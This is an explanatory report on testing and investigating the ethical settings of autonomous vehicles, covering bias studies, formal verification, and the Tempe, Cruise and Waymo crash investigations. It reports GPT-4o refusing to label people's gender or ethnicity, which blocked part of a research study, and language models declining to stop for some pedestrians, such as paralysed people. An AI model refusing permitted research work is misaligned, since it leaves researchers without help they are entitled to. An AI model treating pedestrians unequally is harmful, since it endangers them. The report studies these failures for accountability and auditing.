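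Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, carried out the perception half of such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator. They filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and ran a single detector on the camera images. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector did worse on child-sized bodies unless they were close to the car. That exception is somewhat reassuring, but a car needs to detect pedestrians from further away to slow down gently.

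Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the decision step in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added one fact about the pedestrian, and asked language models whether the car should stop.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Stopped in 92% of scenes with no gender given, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed |
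| Llama-3.1 | Stopped in 95% of scenes for a paralysed pedestrian and in at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Stopped in 98% of scenes for women and 97% for men |
| GPT-4o | Stopped nearly always, with differences of about half a point between some religions |

The Qwen-3 gaps are very large. Perhaps the model inferred that a paralysed person couldn't be about to cross, but a car that drove on for that reason would be just as dangerous. The half-point differences are less concerning, because with thousands of scenes per label, even a difference too small to affect anyone's safety can be statistically significant. Human drivers also treat pedestrians unequally. Yoldas and colleagues cite a US study in which Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer for a car to yield.

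These were general-purpose models answering a yes-or-no question, and most were small enough to run inside a car. Neither they nor the CARLA detector produced a trajectory, so neither test measured how the whole car moves, which an approval authority would care about most.

### Proving that an input makes no difference

A swapped-person test covers only the scenes that someone thought of, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case that a model of the software allows. To check whether the planner depends on age, an inspector can give two copies of it to a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. The copies get the same inputs except for the pedestrian's age, and the solver looks for any situation in which they choose different paths. The inspector can replay any situation it finds. If no such situation exists, the planner can't depend on age.

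Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster published an early proof about ethical choices in 2016. Their example was an autonomous aircraft, according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), and they used model checking, which systematically explores the states a system can reach. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), the same work shows that verification can establish that a system picks the most ethical available plan under a given policy.

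The proof covers only plans that the agent *knows* to be unethical, so a car whose planner satisfies it could still hit a child whom the detector had missed. The proof also can't make up for flaws in the policy. *Algorithmic Ethics* found that some logical consequences of the RSS safety rules were undesirable, so a car could provably follow the rules and still do something the rules' designers wouldn't want.

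A planner that never receives a person's age may still react to a proxy for it, such as height. The inspector would therefore need to repeat the proof for height and for anything else that differs systematically between groups, such as walking speed. Some of those proofs should fail, because a car has to take walking speed into account to predict where a pedestrian will be.

### Asking what the car would have done

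After a crash, an investigator wants to know whether the car would have acted differently if one fact had been different. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built soid, a tool for answering such questions from the car's program and logs. The investigator picks the critical moment, changes one or more facts and names a behaviour. The tool translates the program into logic, and a solver determines whether the car might have behaved that way, or would have in every case those changes allow.

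Judson and colleagues tried it on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way entered a junction because another car was signalling a right turn, but the other car went straight on and they collided. The researchers had trained three versions of the self-driving car. The standard version lost points for crashing, the impatient one earned points only for speed, and the "pathological" one earned points mainly for causing crashes. All three drove into the junction, so nobody could tell from the crash alone which version was driving.

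| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different turn signal have made it wait? | Yes | No | No |
| Could it have waited if the other car's position had also been different? | Yes | No | Yes |

The answers distinguish all three cars. The first row also proves that no turn signal could have changed what the impatient car did in that scene. An investigator could ask the same kind of question about a person's age. If a car had turned left in the RISK version of the scenario with the four pedestrians, the investigator could ask whether it would have hit the truck instead had the single pedestrian been younger.

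soid took about eight seconds to answer each question about the turn signal. Questions that allowed a continuous range of positions took two to five minutes, which is still quick for a crash investigation. A greater obstacle is that soid can't yet analyse deep neural networks, which most perception software and many planners depend on. It also assumes that the logs are accurate and that the program it examines is the one that was running in the car.

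### How a test can mislead

Simulated people may look too artificial to reveal bias. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) changed the skin tone of synthetic people in videos and found several significant differences in how models classified their movements. Nearly all of these differences were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The models may have been unbiased, or the figures too unrealistic to trigger a bias. The CARLA test had a similar weakness because it used only one simulated pedestrian for each skin tone.

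Editing real images helps, but it can change more than the person. When *AutoMT* (2025) used software to add a group of pedestrians to a driving scene, the software also removed the trees, and people who rated the result noticed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) avoids this by editing only the face. This method suits the paper's questions about jobs and salaries better than it suits driving, where a face 30 metres away may be only a few pixels wide.

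The choice of scenes can reverse a result. On real photographs, Pathiraja and colleagues found that their detector did better on people with lighter skin. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on people with darker skin by most measures. A company could also choose scenes in which every pedestrian is close to the car and truthfully report no gap between children and adults. An authority should therefore pick the scenes itself and keep some of them secret until the test.

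An auditor needs the car's software to run these tests. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) quotes Jie Zhang, one of the researchers behind the eight-detector study, as saying that manufacturers don't release the details of their pedestrian detection. Zhang was "quite sure" that their software has the same problems because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. The suspicion is reasonable for children, but the skin-tone result changed between two versions of the paper, so it is weak evidence about software that nobody outside the companies has tested. Without access, an auditor can still drive a car towards child-sized and adult-sized dummies on a track, but this takes far longer and can't reproduce a scene exactly.

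Well-meant safeguards can also hinder testing. GPT-4o refused to guess the gender or ethnicity of people in photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of the image-based part of their study.

### Ignoring a trait or protecting the person

Yoldas and colleagues found that, on average, the models chose to stop more often when given no information about a pedestrian's traits. They suggest filtering out such information before it reaches the driving model. A filter is needed because the software that turned their images into text included the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being instructed to. Filtering out gender or skin tone would remove nothing useful to the car, but filtering out "child" or "blind" would remove a good reason to slow down, since a child may run into the road and a blind person can't see the car coming.

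Li and colleagues want policies that give vulnerable pedestrians more protection, which a car can't provide if it ignores who they are. Treating every detected person identically also does nothing to correct for a detector that misses some groups more often than others. Developers could narrow that gap by giving children extra weight in training, or by having the car brake at a lower detection confidence when the figure is small.

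Equal detection rates aren't enough either. In the CARLA test, the largest difference in detection between body sizes shrank from 9.5 percentage points in clear weather to 3.2 in thick fog, largely because the detector became worse at finding everybody. An auditor who measured only this difference would have rated the detector as fairer in fog. Audits therefore need to report the miss rate for each group as well as the difference between groups.

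A swapped-person test therefore needs different pass criteria for different scenes. In the RISK version, where the European ban on weighing personal characteristics applies, replacing the single pedestrian with a child or a wheelchair user shouldn't change the car's path. In ordinary traffic, the car should fail only if it gives the child less protection than the adult. Cases between these two are harder to judge. If a car moves half a metre away from a child and towards a cyclist on its other side, the child is safer but the cyclist is at greater risk, so the auditor has to record the risk to everyone in the scene.

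## What crash investigations uncover: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Manufacturers rarely open their software to outside testers, but after a serious crash, investigators can often obtain the car's records and work out which settings led to the impact. They did this in unusual detail for crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023. Both cars had settings that traded a pedestrian's safety against something else, such as a smooth ride or a clear lane, though neither car had to choose between victims.

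### Tempe: changing labels and a one-second delay

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table follows the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

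| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
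| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. Uber's software allowed braking to build up only gradually, but the car could still have stopped in roughly 40 metres. It kept its speed because the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

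The software based these predictions on an object's type and past positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after tracking that person under a steady "pedestrian" label, which it never gave Herzberg. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, so the company knew about the danger.

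Each setting below had a benefit and a drawback. The NTSB gives Uber's reasons for the last four, but the benefits in the first two rows are inferences.

| Setting | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard past positions when the label changes | Predictions fit the newest label | The car loses track of a steady movement |
| Assume no intention to cross away from a crosswalk | Fewer stops for people who stay at the roadside | Later braking for people who do cross |
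| Hold back emergency braking for one second | Fewer violent manoeuvres after false alarms | About 19 metres of travel at 43 mph |
| Brake hard only if this would prevent the crash | Reliance on the operator instead of abrupt braking | A faster impact when a crash is unavoidable |
| Switch off Volvo's own emergency braking | No radar interference or conflicting brake commands | No second system to catch a mistake |
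| Use one operator instead of two | More test cars on the road | Nobody to notice a distracted operator |

### Braking to soften a crash

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

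Under this rule, the car braked least when it couldn't avoid a crash, even though a lower speed might then save someone's life. None of the frameworks for distributing harm would lead to such light braking in a case like Tempe, where the record has no mention of anyone else whom harder braking would have endangered.

A rough calculation shows what was at stake. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22.3 metres to go. With full permitted braking from that moment, it would have hit Herzberg at

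v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

or about 17 mph instead of 39. But the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented this. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only to somewhere between 30 and 35 mph.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed a false alarm. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard even when that would only soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this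 is weak evidence for faster roads like the one in Tempe.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result. But in track tests by Thatcham, a British research centre, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before impact.

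### Relying on one operator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to react, because Herzberg was in clear view for at least 5.6 seconds. But Uber's design made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency and gave no warning when the one-second delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to act on. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

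### San Francisco: why the car moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi owned by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with officials, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their scattered timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

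| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the robotaxi's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends a command to brake and steer |
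| 0 | It hits her at about 19 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again |
| +8.8 | It comes to a final stop |

The robotaxi was supposed to make an emergency stop after some collisions and pull over to the edge of the road after others. Exponent found that the car mistook the impact for a side collision, which triggered the pullover. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for a better place to stop. While the car was moving, a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs, which the software detected briefly but never identified as part of a person. The car eventually stopped because its wheels were slipping.

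Pulling over after a collision keeps the road clear and may prevent another crash, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Cruise's cars had often blocked streets and obstructed emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged a design that moved on quickly. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, and although remote staff connected to it within five seconds, the dragging had already begun. Koopman thinks the car should have waited for them, which seems right, since the risk of maiming someone outweighs a short traffic delay.

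### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the pedestrian. It also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman takes this to mean the car had time to stop. That is a demanding standard, because she landed in the lane at that moment and the software would have had to react instantly.

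Koopman's argument about the earlier warning signs is stronger. The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in traffic, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether each would enter the robotaxi's path. Exponent estimates that a car at this speed needs 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking to stop. If the robotaxi had braked in response to the Nissan hitting her, it would have had 2.9 seconds.

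The car had also sped up by about 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. This prioritized progress over a safety margin for unexpected events, and Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### What Cruise told officials

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The city's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi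 hit the pedestrian.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead them. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and its lawyers did not interview the officials. A bad internet connection also can't explain why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The firm's conclusion looks generous given that Cruise admitted, in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

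California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

The fines that followed were small. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the omissions and had offered $75,000. The California Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500. NHTSA then imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and the agreement with prosecutors added $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

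### Waymo and children near schools

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, after media reports, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 2,000 Waymo cars (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

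Waymo had already updated the software by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 23 illegal passes by January, some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

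One of these passes, on 12 January 2026, shows that a remote human doesn't always catch a mistake. A Waymo agent in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past a bus whose stop arms were still out. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, including a passenger car behind the Waymo. This partly supports Waymo's point that people also drive badly around school buses, but a single stop can't show whether people or Waymo's cars do so more often. Waymo's safety chief said that none of the incidents under investigation had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370 reported that the NTSB later added another pass, on 25 March, to its investigation.

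In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to check whether the software update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate, since a longer period and a growing fleet could account for the higher count after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is weak evidence, since schools close for much of the summer and a citation depends on someone reporting the car.

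The collision with a child in Santa Monica raises a different question, because the car braked hard once it detected the child. NHTSA says the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time and that the child, who was running towards the school, had minor injuries. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough for such a street. Waymo says that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, more than twice as fast as its car did. But that comparison takes the car's approach speed as given, so it doesn't show whether the car was cautious enough. The NTSB was also still investigating the Santa Monica crash and the Austin bus incident in March 2026, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

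### What the records held and what they left out

In Tempe, investigators had the driving system's labels, predicted paths and planned actions, video from inside and outside the car, and the operator's streaming history. They depended on Uber for the playback of the sensor data. In San Francisco, Exponent used the car's logs and camera images, while Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the illegal passes, so the school district had evidence that Waymo didn't control.

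The NTSB's published table of the Tempe crash includes the car's plan to steer around Herzberg, but not the alternatives the planner rejected or how it scored them. Exponent's public report is so heavily redacted that a reader can't tell whether it covers rejected paths. Without the scores, an investigator can't determine whether a planner rejected a safer path because it rated the path as dangerous or because it gave more weight to comfort.

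In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. To expose a car's ethical rule, such a recorder would need to store:

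- each person or object detected, with its label, confidence and predicted path
- every trajectory the planner considered, with its collision probabilities, estimated harm and score
- any rule that overrode the scores, such as Uber's one-second delay
- the software version, map and settings in use

This wouldn't take much storage. A planner that scores 100 trajectories ten times a second, at one kilobyte each, produces about 60 megabytes a minute, and the recorder could overwrite old data unless something went wrong. In the RISK version of the scenario with the four pedestrians, investigators could tell from the log whether a car hit the truck because it had counted expected deaths or because it had overlooked the passenger.

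The recorder would also need to save data when there is no crash, because a car can pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. It can store only what the software calculated. In Tempe, it would have recorded a low risk for a stationary object in the next lane, and only the raw sensor data could show that the object was a woman walking. If the car used a trained network that produced no scores, investigators would have to rerun the scene with some of the facts changed.

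### What each enforcement tool changed

Approval before sale and routine reporting are meant to catch faults early. After a crash or a series of violations, authorities and victims have other options.

| Tool | Case | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Waymo and school buses | Put the software update on the official record, though cars continued to pass buses |
| Recall | Cruise, 950 cars | Changed how the cars respond to a collision |
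| Permit suspension | Cruise in California | Ended driverless service there and led to a shutdown elsewhere |
| Fines | Cruise | Cost about $2.1 million in total, mostly for incomplete or false reporting |
| Prosecution | The operator in Tempe | Led to three years' probation for one person |
| Civil liability | Uber and Cruise | Led to private settlements with Herzberg's family and the injured pedestrian |

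A recall changes the car's behaviour most directly, but its effect depends on the remedy. It can also come with limits on where cars drive while engineers work on a fix. When Waymo's software put its cars at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways, the company restricted freeway driving until it had an update, according to NHTSA. It did not accept a similar restriction over the school bus problem, which it considered solved.

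The permit suspension had the fastest effect, partly because Cruise could not pay and carry on. The fines punished Cruise for what it had left out of its reports, but did not set a rule for when a car may move after hitting someone. They still matter for audits, because investigators can't examine a setting if the company hides what the car did.

In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That division of responsibility may seem unfair to anyone who also blames the braking delay built into the software, and the conviction gave engineers no reason to change it.

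Civil claims can compensate victims and make dangerous designs expensive, but a private settlement produces no public finding about the design. US law also bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a victim's lawyers have to prove fault from other evidence.

Uber removed the braking delay without being penalized, after internal and external reviews during which NTSB investigators told the company about the safety problems they had found. This was the clearest change to a car's priorities in these cases. The NTSB can't order a company to change anything, so its influence depended on its access to the records, its published findings, and the company's willingness to act.
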